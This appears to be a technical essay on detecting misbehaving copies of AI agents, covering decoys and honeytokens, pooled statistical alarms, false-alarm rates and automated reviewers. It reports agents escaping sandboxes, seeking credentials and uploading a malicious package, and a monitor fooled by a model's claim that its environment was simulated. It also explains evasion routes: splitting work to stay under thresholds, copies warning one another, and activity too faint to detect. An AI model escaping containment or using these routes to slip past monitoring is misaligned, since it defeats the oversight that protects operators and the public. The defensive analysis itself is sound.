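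The closest test on AI agents had a similar result to Tularosa on progress. In Tracebit's June benchmark, far fewer agents achieved full compromise after a hint that there might be deception, which Tracebit attributes to agents second-guessing every resource they consider. The result doesn't show whether the agents set off more or fewer alarms. Agents may also be better than people at recognising decoys. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites work by Cordeiro and colleagues in which prompting made agents good at spotting honeypots. A detailed message from another copy could well have the same effect.

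Frustration and tiredness probably don't carry over, but mistaken beliefs can. For four of the models Tracebit tested, its fake report that real targets were decoys kept nearly every run from reaching an objective. Astra still reached one in most of the runs that combined the report with the other traps. If copies share warnings, one that mistakes a real target for a decoy could keep all the others away from it. Deception made some Tularosa participants more cautious and others less. But a thousand copies of one model may all react the same way, so the defender could see either a burst of alarms or none.

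### Watching the channel

Copies have to send warnings through some channel, and if the defender can monitor it, sharing can work to the defender's advantage. No legitimate task needs a decoy, so hardly any legitimate message should mention one. If the defender searches the copies' messages for the names of the decoys, the warning sets off an alarm. A log of who opened the message then identifies the copies that received it. In the example with similar decoys, the defender would have one alert from the folder and, soon afterwards, a list of up to 99 other copies that had received the warning.

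Honeytokens can also reveal a channel between copies that the defender didn't know about. Suppose each copy's environment contains a different random string. If a string planted for one copy turns up in another copy's request to the model, information has passed between them, and the defender can tell where it came from. Anthropic's honeytoken filter already searches requests for registered strings, so most of the extra work would be creating and tracking the strings. The filter would also block the copy that received the string, so a defender who wanted to follow the information further would have to record the match without blocking.

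A search for exact strings misses a warning that describes the trap in other words. Catching such warnings requires reading the messages, which Anthropic has shown is possible on a very large scale. It searched 481 million transcripts, including the logs of subagents, by first scanning for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

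That search looked for a known sign in old records, which is much easier than spotting an unfamiliar kind of message while the copies are still running. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring, which reviews records afterwards, to most internal use of its frontier agents. This can uncover a channel, but too late to stop a warning that spreads in minutes. To stop such a warning, the defender needs an automatic check on each message before another copy reads it.

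How well monitoring the copies' messages works depends on the channel. The operator carries every message between a parent and its subagents, so it can check them all. Where separate runs have no reason to communicate, any message is suspicious, and an alarm can flag it regardless of its content. Warnings about a decoy are harder to find in a large team that is supposed to talk, like the agents that exchanged 2.7 million messages on the fluid problem, because each warning is one message among millions. If the copies use an outside website, as some OpenAI agents did with a German wiki, the defender may see only that they are connecting to it.

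Defenders can share warnings as well. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations at once. A decoy at any one of them could in principle have alerted the rest, but an alert protects only the organisations that receive it before the agents arrive. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a global exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would pool such signals, because no single organisation sees enough of this kind of attack.

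## When no single copy does enough to raise an alarm

A decoy raises an alarm the first time any copy touches it, but a threshold alarm goes off only when the activity it counts reaches a set level. If the defender keeps a separate count for each copy, spreading the same work across more copies lowers each count.

Splitting the earlier job of looking in 2,000 places among a hundred copies didn't change the chance of touching a decoy. Splitting the job does matter if the decoys are replaced with an alarm that fires when any one instance opens more than 500 places in a day. A single agent doing the whole job in a day would set off the alarm about a quarter of the way through. A hundred copies would do the same work without setting it off, because each would open only 20 places.

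This can happen without anyone intending it. A parent agent that divides a task among subagents to finish sooner also lowers each subagent's total. A limit that worked for a single agent last year may therefore have stopped working, even though nobody changed it.

People who run login servers have long known this problem. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours from 138 different addresses. Each address made fewer than two attempts on average, as a forgetful user might. The attack was obvious from the full log, because the usernames continued in alphabetical order from one address to the next. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that monitoring AI agents separately becomes less likely to catch any of the attackers as more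 of them act together.

### Judging one source at a time

A defender can respond by learning more from each source's behaviour. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) does this for port scans, in which a remote machine tries many addresses on a network to see which respond. Legitimate users mostly connect to machines that exist, while scanners have to guess addresses, so a failed connection is evidence of scanning.

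The method assumes that 80% of a legitimate source's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. A scanner's attempt is therefore four times as likely to fail, so each failure multiplies a running ratio by four and each success divides it by four. The method classifies the source as a scanner when the ratio reaches 99 and clears it when the ratio falls to 1/99. Four failures in a row give 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, which is above the threshold of 99.

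Jung and colleagues tested this method on a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Excluding worms, it flagged 96% of the scanners after an average of 4.1 attempts, and 96% of the sources it flagged were scanners. Two existing tools caught 15% and 13% of the same scanners, after an average of 21 and 14 attempts. Most of the legitimate sources the method flagged were web crawlers and proxies. The 96% probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the test was nearly circular, as the researchers admit. They had no full list of the real scanners, so they identified most of them by their high share of failed connections, which the method also looks for.

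Jung and colleagues did not try to detect scans spread over many sources, since their method calculates each source's ratio separately. This leaves out scans like the one a botnet made of the whole internet in 2011. The smaller of the two networks they studied had 512 addresses, and a network that size would have received roughly 600 of the botnet's probes, mostly from different sources. One failed attempt raises a source's ratio to four, far below the threshold of 99. Jung and colleagues suggested that a later method might combine such weak evidence from many sources.

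### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a defender measures how many commands fail per hour in each instance, and misbehaving instances average 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much ordinary instances vary) more failures than ordinary ones. With an alarm set at three standard deviations above the ordinary average, about 0.13% of ordinary instances would trigger it in a given hour, compared with 0.35% of misbehaving ones. The shift is too small to detect in practice by watching any one instance.

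Now add up the readings of 400 misbehaving instances. The total shifts by 400 × 0.3 = 120. The random variation in the total grows only to √400 = 20, because many of the ups and downs cancel out. The total is therefore 120/20 = 6 standard deviations above normal, and an alarm at three would fire 99.9% of the time. In general, n instances that each shift by δ produce a pooled shift of

δ × √n

If only a fraction f of the instances takes part, the pooled shift falls to f × δ × √n, because the others add only noise.

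| Share of instances taking part | Pooled shift with 400 instances | Instances needed for a pooled shift of six |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 400 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1,600 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 6,400 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 40,000 |

Halving the share of instances that take part quadruples the number the defender has to observe. The defender can recover part of this loss by knowing which instances belong together. If 40 of the 400 take part and the defender can add up those 40 alone, the pooled shift is 0.3 × √40 = 1.9 instead of 0.6.

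The calculation also assumes that ordinary variation in one instance is independent of variation in the others. A slow server can make commands fail in every instance at once, and this shared noise doesn't average out. If ρ is the correlation between two instances, the pooled shift shrinks by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). A correlation of 1% cuts the six standard deviations to 2.7, and at that correlation adding instances can't raise the figure above 0.3/√0.01 = 3. The defender can remove some of the shared noise by comparing the group with other instances that used the same servers on the same day.

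Adding up readings is also not always the best way to combine them. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* compares three ways to detect steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files, in a large collection of pictures when the test is too unreliable to settle the matter for any one picture. The first is to count the pictures that test positive, but this ignores how strongly each one does. The second is to average the readings, which uses that information and works well if extreme readings are rare. In the detectors Ker examined, they were often common enough to slow the gain from each extra picture. Counts of failed commands may have the same weakness, since one broken script can produce thousands of failures. The third is to calculate how much more likely the whole set of readings would be if some pictures held hidden data than if none did. This is the most powerful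 of the three in principle, but it requires a good model of what innocent readings look like.

### A few instances among many

Averages are nearly useless if only 20 of 10,000 instances take part. Even if each of the 20 reads 1.8 standard deviations above normal, the average rises by only 20 × 1.8/√10,000 = 0.36 of its own standard deviation. It is better to check whether more instances than expected have high readings.

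Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed this idea from a story that the statistician John Tukey told students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, but chance alone should have produced 12.5. The same comparison works for instances. If 1% of ordinary instances exceed a limit by chance, about 100 out of 10,000 should exceed it. If 140 do, the excess of 40 is about four times the standard deviation of that count, √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 9.95. It is then very unlikely that all 140 exceeded the limit by chance, even though none of them looks especially suspicious on its own.

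The method, which Tukey named higher criticism, repeats this comparison at many limits and keeps the largest excess. Donoho and Jin show that, for faint signals, the most informative limit is about twice as far above normal as the misbehaving instances' average. As the limit rises, fewer misbehaving instances exceed it, but ordinary instances above it become rare even faster.

They also describe a boundary beyond which no method can work. Suppose m of n instances take part. If m is between the fourth root and the square root of n, each one has to shift by more than about

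√(ln(n/m²))

standard deviations. If m is smaller than the fourth root, the requirement is √(2 ln n) − √(2 ln m). The table applies these formulas to 10,000 instances.

| Instances taking part | Smallest detectable shift in each | Pooled shift if the defender simply adds up all the readings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Below the boundary, the chances of a false alarm and a miss together approach 100%, which is no better than guessing, even if the defender knows exactly how many instances are taking part and how strongly. Above the boundary, higher criticism works without that knowledge. Looking only at the most extreme reading works just as well when ten or fewer instances take part, but between ten and a hundred, that method needs a stronger signal than higher criticism. These results are for very large n, and with 10,000 instances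 a defender would need clearly stronger signals than the table gives.

The theory starts from readings that follow a bell curve, but data about agents often won't. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), higher criticism also reaches the boundary for many other kinds of readings, but it is unclear whether anyone can adapt it to do as well when each instance supplies several measurements at once. An agent supplies several, such as failed commands, files opened and addresses contacted.

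A shift of 0.3 in 20 of 10,000 instances is far below the boundary, but the defender can raise the shift above it by watching for longer. Over 36 hours, combining independent hourly readings from one instance increases a shift of 0.3 to 0.3 × √36 = 1.8.

### A running sum that resets at zero

Watching for longer raises the question of when to start counting, because the defender doesn't know when the misbehaviour will begin. The usual answer is a rule called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each new reading x, it updates a running sum S:

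new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

Here x is the amount by which the reading exceeds the normal average, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the defender wants to detect. In normal times the sum tends to fall, and the rule resets it to zero whenever it would go negative. After a shift it tends to rise, and an alarm fires when it passes a limit h. Without the reset, a quiet month would push the sum far below zero, and misbehaviour would have to raise it all the way back up before the alarm could fire.

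A higher h means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. With a well-chosen h, the average delay is approximately

ln γ / I

where γ is the average time the defender wants between false alarms and I is the information in each observation, a measure of how well one reading distinguishes misbehaviour from normal activity. For a shift of δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2.

Suppose each instance supplies one reading a minute and the defender accepts a false alarm every 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. A shift of 0.3 gives I = 0.045, so detecting it in one instance takes about 8.5/0.045 = 189 minutes. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, allowing one false alarm every 500,000 minutes, or about once a year, would lengthen the delay to just 292 minutes.

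If the defender pools m instances that all shift at once, the information adds up and the delay is approximately

ln γ / (m × I)

Ten instances reduce the 189 minutes to 19, and 40 reduce them to five. With 400, the shift should be clear from the first reading.

The calculation for many streams assumes the defender knows which ones will change. Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, simulated the harder case where the defender doesn't know, using 10,000 independent streams of readings, some of which shift by one standard deviation. The table gives the average number of readings before each rule raised an alarm. All three rules had about the same false-alarm rate, one per 5,000 readings.

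| Streams that change | Watch only the most extreme stream | Add up every stream's running sum | Chan's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 247 | 38 |
| 10 | 19 | 47 | 13 |
| 100 | 14 | 12 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

When the defender knows which single stream will change, the formula gives a delay of 17 readings, so having to search 10,000 streams roughly doubles the delay. Adding up every running sum detects the change very quickly when all the streams change but very slowly when only one does, because noise from the other 9,999 hides it. Chan's rule gives less weight to streams that look normal, and it is the fastest or close to the fastest in every case. A defender who doesn't know how many copies will take part should therefore prefer a rule like Chan's to a plain total.

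Copies may also start to misbehave at different times. A monitor can allow for this by keeping a separate running sum for each stream and combining the sums afterwards. Identifying which streams changed can take longer than detecting that some did. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) shows that the delay in identifying them is also a logarithmic term divided by the information per observation, even when the streams depend on one another.

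### Eight years of logins at a laboratory

The fullest test of pooled detection on real intruders comes from the same laboratory in Berkeley. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) looked for groups of machines that worked together to break in through SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote machine, by trying usernames and passwords until a combination worked. The laboratory's central log ran from January 2005 to December 2012 and contained 12.9 million login attempts on 2,243 servers from about 154,000 remote machines. The study used the 5.4 million attempts made with passwords.

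Javed and Paxson first removed 7,476 machines that had at least 20 failed logins on one server within an hour and no successful ones, since an ordinary per-source limit would catch them. This left about 500 logins on a typical day.

The first stage looks for a change across the whole site. It counts the failed logins in each batch of 100 attempts, whoever made them. Counting by batch instead of by the hour speeds up the detector during a heavy attack, because batches fill faster.

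Legitimate users failed about seven times per batch, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If every attempt had the same independent 7% chance of failing, the standard deviation would have been only about 2.6. Users differ in how often they fail, and somebody who has forgotten a password will probably fail again. Javed and Paxson therefore used a beta-binomial model, like the one used earlier for copies facing a decoy. The extra spread corresponds to a correlation of just under 2% between attempts in the same batch, so the small correlations that limit pooling occur in real logs.

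A CUSUM rule then tracks the count. Javed and Paxson wanted to detect a rise of ten failures per batch, so they set the allowance at five, and the running sum grows by the number of failures above 12 in each batch. Suppose five batches contain 17, 16, 19, 15 and 18 failures. The sum goes to 5, 9, 16, 19 and 25, and passes the limit of 20 at the fifth batch, although no batch is three standard deviations above the average. The table converts the false-alarm figures that Javed and Paxson calculated for different limits into time, at the laboratory's usual five batches a day.

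| Limit on the running sum | Average time between false alarms | Average batches to detect an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 days | 3 |
| 20 | 2 years | 5 |
| 30 | 55 years | 7 |
| 40 | about 1,450 years | 9 |

Each increase of ten in the limit multiplies the time between false alarms by about 26 but adds only two batches to the delay, consistent with the logarithm in the delay formula.

Javed and Paxson chose a limit of 20, for which they calculated one false alarm every 3,720 batches, or about one every two years. That makes about four in the eight years. (They give two a year and 16 in all, which appears to be a slip.) When they removed the likely attackers from the data and ran the detector on the rest, it raised 12, about three times as many as predicted. This is probably because bad batches tend to follow one another, whereas the calculation treats each batch as independent.

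One busy machine can also cause a site-wide alarm, so the detector excludes the machine with the most failures and checks whether the alarm would still have fired. This eliminated about three quarters of the alarms.

**The second stage** identifies which machines took part. It rules out any machine that has previously logged in successfully under the same username, or under one that differs by a single character, since the difference is probably a typing mistake. It then looks for "coordination glue", Javed and Paxson's term for machines targeting the same servers or usernames. They did this partly by hand, which was feasible because the first stage left so few periods to examine.

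Of the 99 periods that the first stage passed on, nine were false alarms. In 62 of the other 90, the machines targeted a common set of servers, and in 25 they all tried the username "root". The remaining three had no pattern that Javed and Paxson could identify. They grouped the 90 periods into 35 campaigns, the longest of which lasted about a month and a half. They identified 9,306 attacking machines and wrongly included only 37 legitimate ones. Two campaigns got into the laboratory's systems, and the laboratory apparently missed one of them.

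Sixteen of the campaigns also appeared in logs from other sites, so the machines were probably trying targets all over the internet. But at least one campaign targeted the laboratory specifically. Its 88 machines all tried the same six usernames in September 2008, and all six were valid there.

No single server would have detected any of the 35 campaigns by counting failures from each attacking machine. However, a detector that followed each attacking machine across the whole network would have caught a large share of them, so pooling evidence from different attackers contributed less than the first result suggests. Javed and Paxson name three campaigns that this detector would also have missed. For most of the others, combining the servers' logs would have been enough.

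The study doesn't give a hit rate, because nobody knows how many campaigns went undetected. The figure of 37 is also somewhat uncertain. Javed and Paxson counted a flagged machine as an attacker if none of its logins succeeded during the attack or later, and a legitimate user who gave up would look the same.

### How much activity can stay hidden

Pooling also limits how much a group can do unnoticed, and this limit grows more slowly than the group. Suppose a pooled alarm fires when the total is three standard deviations above normal. With 400 instances, the standard deviation of the total is 20, so an excess of up to 60 could pass as chance. With 40,000 instances, the standard deviation is 200, so the excess could reach 600, which is only ten times as much hidden activity from a hundred times as many instances.

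This is the square-root law. Ker found it in collections of pictures, where the amount of data someone can safely hide grows only as the square root of the number of pictures. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested a version for single images of different sizes, and the results for three real hiding methods and four detection methods closely matched the law. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves a similar result for messages sent over a noisy channel. If the sender uses the channel n times and tries to send more than the order of √n bits, then as n grows, either a listener will almost certainly detect the transmission or the recipient won't be able to read it.

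The law depends on the defender knowing the system's normal behavior. In the proof, the listener knows everything about the system except a secret that the sender and recipient share. A real defender has to estimate the normal average. If the estimate is off by 0.05 standard deviations per instance, smaller shifts can remain hidden however many instances the defender pools, and the hidden total can grow in proportion to the number of instances. Such errors are likely in practice, since the Berkeley laboratory's normal failure rate seemed to fall from 2005 to 2008 and then rose again in 2009. The law also has exceptions in theory, and *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) mentions a type of channel that carries information through the timing of messages, where hidden communication can continue at a constant rate.

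Even where the law holds, the amount of hidden activity keeps growing with the size of the group, although the hidden share shrinks. The law is most reassuring about activity that must be large to do harm, such as guessing millions of passwords. It offers no protection against a single harmful act, such as reading one real password. That act barely changes any total, so the defender needs a decoy or a block at the right place.

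### What a defender needs in order to pool

Pooling requires shared logs. Javed and Paxson could add up failures across 2,243 servers because they all reported to one place. At Hugging Face, nobody combined the signals from different security layers in time. With AI agents, different organisations hold different parts of the record. The company that runs the model can see every request to it, while a business whose systems the agents visit can see only what happens there. Neither can work out the total alone if the agents use several models or visit several businesses.

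Defenders also need to know which instances belong together. The operator already knows this for a parent and its subagents. Separate runs are harder to group, and the OpenAI tests show how much the choice of group can matter. About 1,200 agents used the second message board. If 20,000 were running and each of the 1,200 shifted some measurement by 0.3 standard deviations, the pooled shift would be 2.5 standard errors across all 20,000 but 10.4 across the 1,200 alone. The defender could not have identified exactly those agents in advance, but most of them had impossible ExploitGym tasks, so grouping the runs by task would have brought many of them together.

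An outside defender has less information. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, group login attempts by traces of the software behind them, reasoning that one attacker will probably run the same software on every machine. Automatic methods like this have become more necessary since Javed and Paxson sorted their cases by hand. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Mining Threat Intelligence from Billion-scale SSH Brute-Force Attacks*, analysed 11 billion attacks on a single American computing centre. For AI agents, shared software is a weaker clue, because thousands of unrelated customers may use the same model and tools. A shared account, parent or task would narrow the group much further. A defender can try several groupings, but each one adds its own false alarms.

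OpenAI's agents all used the same login for the package store, so a limit on that login would have applied to their combined activity without any special method. But responders couldn't have used the login to identify which agent was responsible.

An alert from a decoy usually identifies the instance that touched it but gives no information about the others. A defender can start from that instance, find the others that share its task, account or parent, and add up the evidence within that smaller group. Signals too faint to notice among all the running instances may then be strong enough to detect.

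## False alarms when thousands of copies are watched

Thousands of copies do mostly legitimate work, which must almost never set off a tripwire. A false-alarm rate that causes no trouble with one copy may, with ten thousand copies, produce more alarms than anyone can check, and nearly all of them may be false.

### Rare events and good tests

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses a medical test to explain the problem. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000, and the test is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. Among a million people, 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. But so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, so a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The share of people who have the disease is the base rate, and the base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of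 ignoring it.

The same reasoning applies to alarms. If b is the base rate of misbehaviour, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real:

b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Axelsson considered a small network of a few dozen computers that might write a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching only 70% of intrusions would lower that share to 58%, whereas raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 would lower it to 2%. Several detectors in published tests of the time had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than one in 100,000.

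### Six runs among 141,006

Axelsson had to guess how often intrusions happen, but Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests gives an actual count for AI agents. On 23 July 2026 the company began searching old transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Six of the 141,006 runs had gained access to real systems, or about one in 23,500, which is roughly twice the base rate Axelsson assumed.

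The table shows what different monitors would have flagged in those runs.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate per run | Real cases flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 5.9 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.9 | 141 | 4% |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 81% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 75% |

Counting the seventh run, which Anthropic found in August, would barely change these figures. But if agents misbehaved a tenth as often, only 30% of the flags in the third row would be correct, even with the same monitor. Each alarm is therefore less believable when models behave better, which is a problem for a defender who wants staff to keep taking alarms seriously.

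A false-alarm rate also means little without its unit. One false alarm per 100,000 actions is a much looser standard than one per 100,000 runs. At the per-action rate, a run of 1,000 actions would have a 1% chance of a false alarm, and if the harmless runs in Anthropic's review were that long, they would again produce about 1,400 false alarms. Runs in such tests can be that long. In one of the incidents, Opus 4.7 first came across the outside company at action 1,816, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

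### Keeping the total constant

Suppose each copy takes 1,000 actions a day, and the alarm fires by mistake once per 100,000 actions. One copy causes a false alarm about every 100 days. Ten thousand copies take ten million actions and cause 100 false alarms a day.

If the copies take ten million actions a day and the defender's staff can check only ten false alarms a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most one per million actions. The highest rate the defender can allow is the number of false alarms the staff can check in a day divided by the number of actions the copies take in a day. If the number of copies grows tenfold and the staff can't check any more alarms, the rate has to be ten times lower.

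The defender lowers a threshold alarm's false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, which also makes the alarm miss more harmful actions. The next table assumes that ordinary readings follow a bell curve, that readings for harmful actions average four standard deviations above the ordinary mean, and that staff can check ten false alarms a day.

| Copies | Allowed false-alarm rate per action | Limit, in standard deviations | Hit rate per harmful action |
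|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 95% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 82% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 4.8 | 23% |

The limit only has to double, but that lowers the hit rate from 95% to 23%. The loss mostly affects detection of copies that misbehave alone. If ten of the 10,000 copies each take one harmful action, and their readings vary independently, the chance that at least one sets off the alarm is still 92%. Pooled alarms can also use a lower limit, because they require only one decision per group instead of one per action. Neither advantage helps catch a single copy that takes one harmful action.

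The defender can reduce false alarms from decoys, which have no alert limit to raise, by removing some of them or by waiting for a second contact before alerting anyone. Suppose honest agents touch any given decoy 1% of the time and misbehaving agents 90% of the time. Requiring contact with two decoys would lower those rates to 0.01% and 81% if the contacts were independent. Honest agents' contacts probably aren't independent, because an agent that searches every folder will find both decoys.

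Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent, uses a similar rule. A classifier checks the agent's actions before they run, and the user gets a warning only after three denials in a row. If the classifier wrongly denied 1% of honest actions, independently, three denials in a row would start at one action in a million. But the rule also suppresses warnings in real cases. Anthropic's test on records of the incidents found that auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of those by an internal research model. At 7%, three independent denials in a row would start at about one action in 2,900. In practice, denials probably cluster, which would make three in a row more common in both honest and harmful runs.

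False alarms also come in clusters when copies behave alike. If a thousand honest copies receive a task that involves searching a folder with a decoy in it, the defender may get a thousand alarms within minutes. The monthly average could still look acceptable, but nobody could check them all that day. Grouping alarms by task would turn the thousand into one investigation, but staff might then check a few copies, find them harmless and dismiss the rest, including one that did something else after touching the decoy.

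### Honest agents that touch decoys

Decoys are supposed to cause few false alarms because no legitimate task needs them. That argument is based on human users, who rarely open files they have no use for. An AI agent looking for a setting may search a whole directory for a word, and the output can include text from every file that contains it. Anthropic's honeytoken filter reacts to any honeytoken in that output, whatever the agent was looking for.

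Agents doing ordinary work also look for credentials. Anthropic says that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. A honeytoken among those credentials would have set off an alarm. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, so the alarm would have been useful, but it could have led an analyst to look for an intruder when the cause was an overeager assistant.

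The available rates come from tests designed to tempt agents. In O'Rahilly and Kaviani's Siren evaluation, the newest models reached outside their sandbox in 21 to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6%. If a decoy caught every reach outside, between 2 and 8% of its alarms would involve misuse. The rest would be false alarms only if the defender didn't care about escapes without misuse.

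The rate also depends on the model. Anthropic gave its models software, data and operations tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A company that measures its alarm rate with one model and then switches to another could see that rate rise or fall sharply, even if its decoys stay the same.

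None of these figures gives the rate of innocent contact in everyday work, where most tasks are possible and nobody has planted a temptation. Ghifiardi's two trials with an honest agent, one of which used the bait, can't establish that rate either.

A defender can measure the false-alarm rate by planting decoys with silent alarms and counting contacts during normal work. If n independent sessions produce no contact, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 sessions without a contact. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would have enough sessions in a month. But if most of them run near-identical copies on the same few tasks, they amount to far fewer independent tests.

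### When people stop checking

Axelsson argued that staff would learn to ignore a detector if half its alarms were false, even if there were few enough alarms to check them all. Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had yet done such experiments on security staff, and took these studies to suggest that most operators would lose faith in the device well before half its alarms were false. The paper also cites a 1948 observation that guards are more likely to be lax about alarms during normal working hours, when they are more used to false ones.

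This is indirect evidence for security teams today, and operators of dangerous machinery may be more or less patient than analysts at a screen. But it fits how users of Anthropic's coding agent paid less attention to permission requests as the requests added up.

Too many false alarms can also lead a company to turn the alarm off. Anthropic doesn't use its cyber classifiers or auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. The cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, but they fired within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise, so they would presumably have fired on honest runs with the same instructions. Even when looking only at the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every incident, including many before the model had reached the internet. Staff can't use an alarm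 that fires throughout an attack exercise to tell when the agent has moved from the practice target to a real company.

Fewer alarms would not fix every mistake, however, since OpenAI's responders let a run continue even after investigating the genuine alert of 27 June.

### Automated reviewers

At the largest scales, people can't do the first check. Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. One person working full time would need about 380 years to review those transcripts at five minutes each. Anthropic gave the job to Claude instead, and The Next Web doubts that many other developers could run a search this large.

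The first stage flagged so many transcripts because a transcript can contain a web address for many harmless reasons. The second stage therefore needed an extremely low false-alarm rate. At 1%, it would have passed 92,000 harmless transcripts on to people, and at one in 100,000, it would have passed on 92. The false-alarm rates of two stages can be multiplied together only if the stages make independent mistakes, and their hit rates then multiply too. If each stage independently catches 90% of real cases, together they catch 81%.

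In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) tested such a system on recorded runs of agents doing office tasks. A set of rules first selects risky actions, such as sending data out after reading something sensitive. A language model then reviews each selected action in light of the agent's earlier actions. It flags the run after one verdict of "malicious" or three of "suspicious". The model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had also refined the rules and its own instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed cases and false alarms.

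| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Review selected actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Reviewing only the actions selected by rules cut the cost by more than two thirds and halved the false alarms, but missed more harmful runs. Reviewing every action caught ten harmful runs that the selective review missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that mattered. Two of these skipped actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by number without the button's text. In the other five runs, the reviewer received the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

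The false-alarm rates are rough because the samples were small. The system flagged four of the 68 harmless runs in the test (5.9%) and eight of 33 in a separate set (24.2%). More than half of the test runs were harmful, so 59 of the system's 63 flags were correct. At the much lower base rate in Anthropic's review, a system with the test's hit and false-alarm rates would flag four or five of the six real cases and about 8,300 harmless runs, so about one flag in 1,900 would be correct.

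In 14 of the 59 correctly flagged runs, the reviewer model's safety training made it refuse to assess the material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Without those refusals, the hit rate could be as low as 55.6%. One request went through only after the researchers removed the word "silently" from a task about taking screenshots. Treating refusals as alarms is cautious, but in security testing, where legitimate work looks harmful, it could flag a large share of all runs.

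Agents' own explanations can mislead a reviewer too. Anthropic used one of its after-the-fact monitors to review the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

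A monitor that never saw the reasoning would have missed the internal research model's incident, which was caught only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. A defender could review each run both with and without the reasoning and flag it if either review raised a concern. This would have caught both incidents, but it would also produce the false alarms of both reviews, with any overlap counted once. Using more copies of the same reviewer would help less, since an explanation that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

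### Checking a decoy contact

The best reply to the base-rate problem is that some alarms are quick to check. If a hundred false alarms a day take two minutes each, one person can check them all in just over three hours. At half an hour each, they take 50 hours, which is more than six people can do in a working day. The false-alarm rate a defender can accept therefore depends on how long each check takes, which gives decoys an advantage because their alarms are quick to check.

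A unique random string identifies the decoy the agent reached. With a filter like Anthropic's, the blocked request also contains the conversation, usually including the command that returned the string. An analyst can see whether the agent was searching a whole directory or went straight to the file, and whether it then tried to use the credential. A program could answer most of these questions before a person reviews the alert. A high count of failed commands is much less informative, because a broken script and an attack can produce the same number.

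Finding out why an agent touched the decoy takes longer. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. Anthropic then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity, and by September it had concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness also played a part. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

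## From alarm to stop: how fast to act, and how many copies to halt

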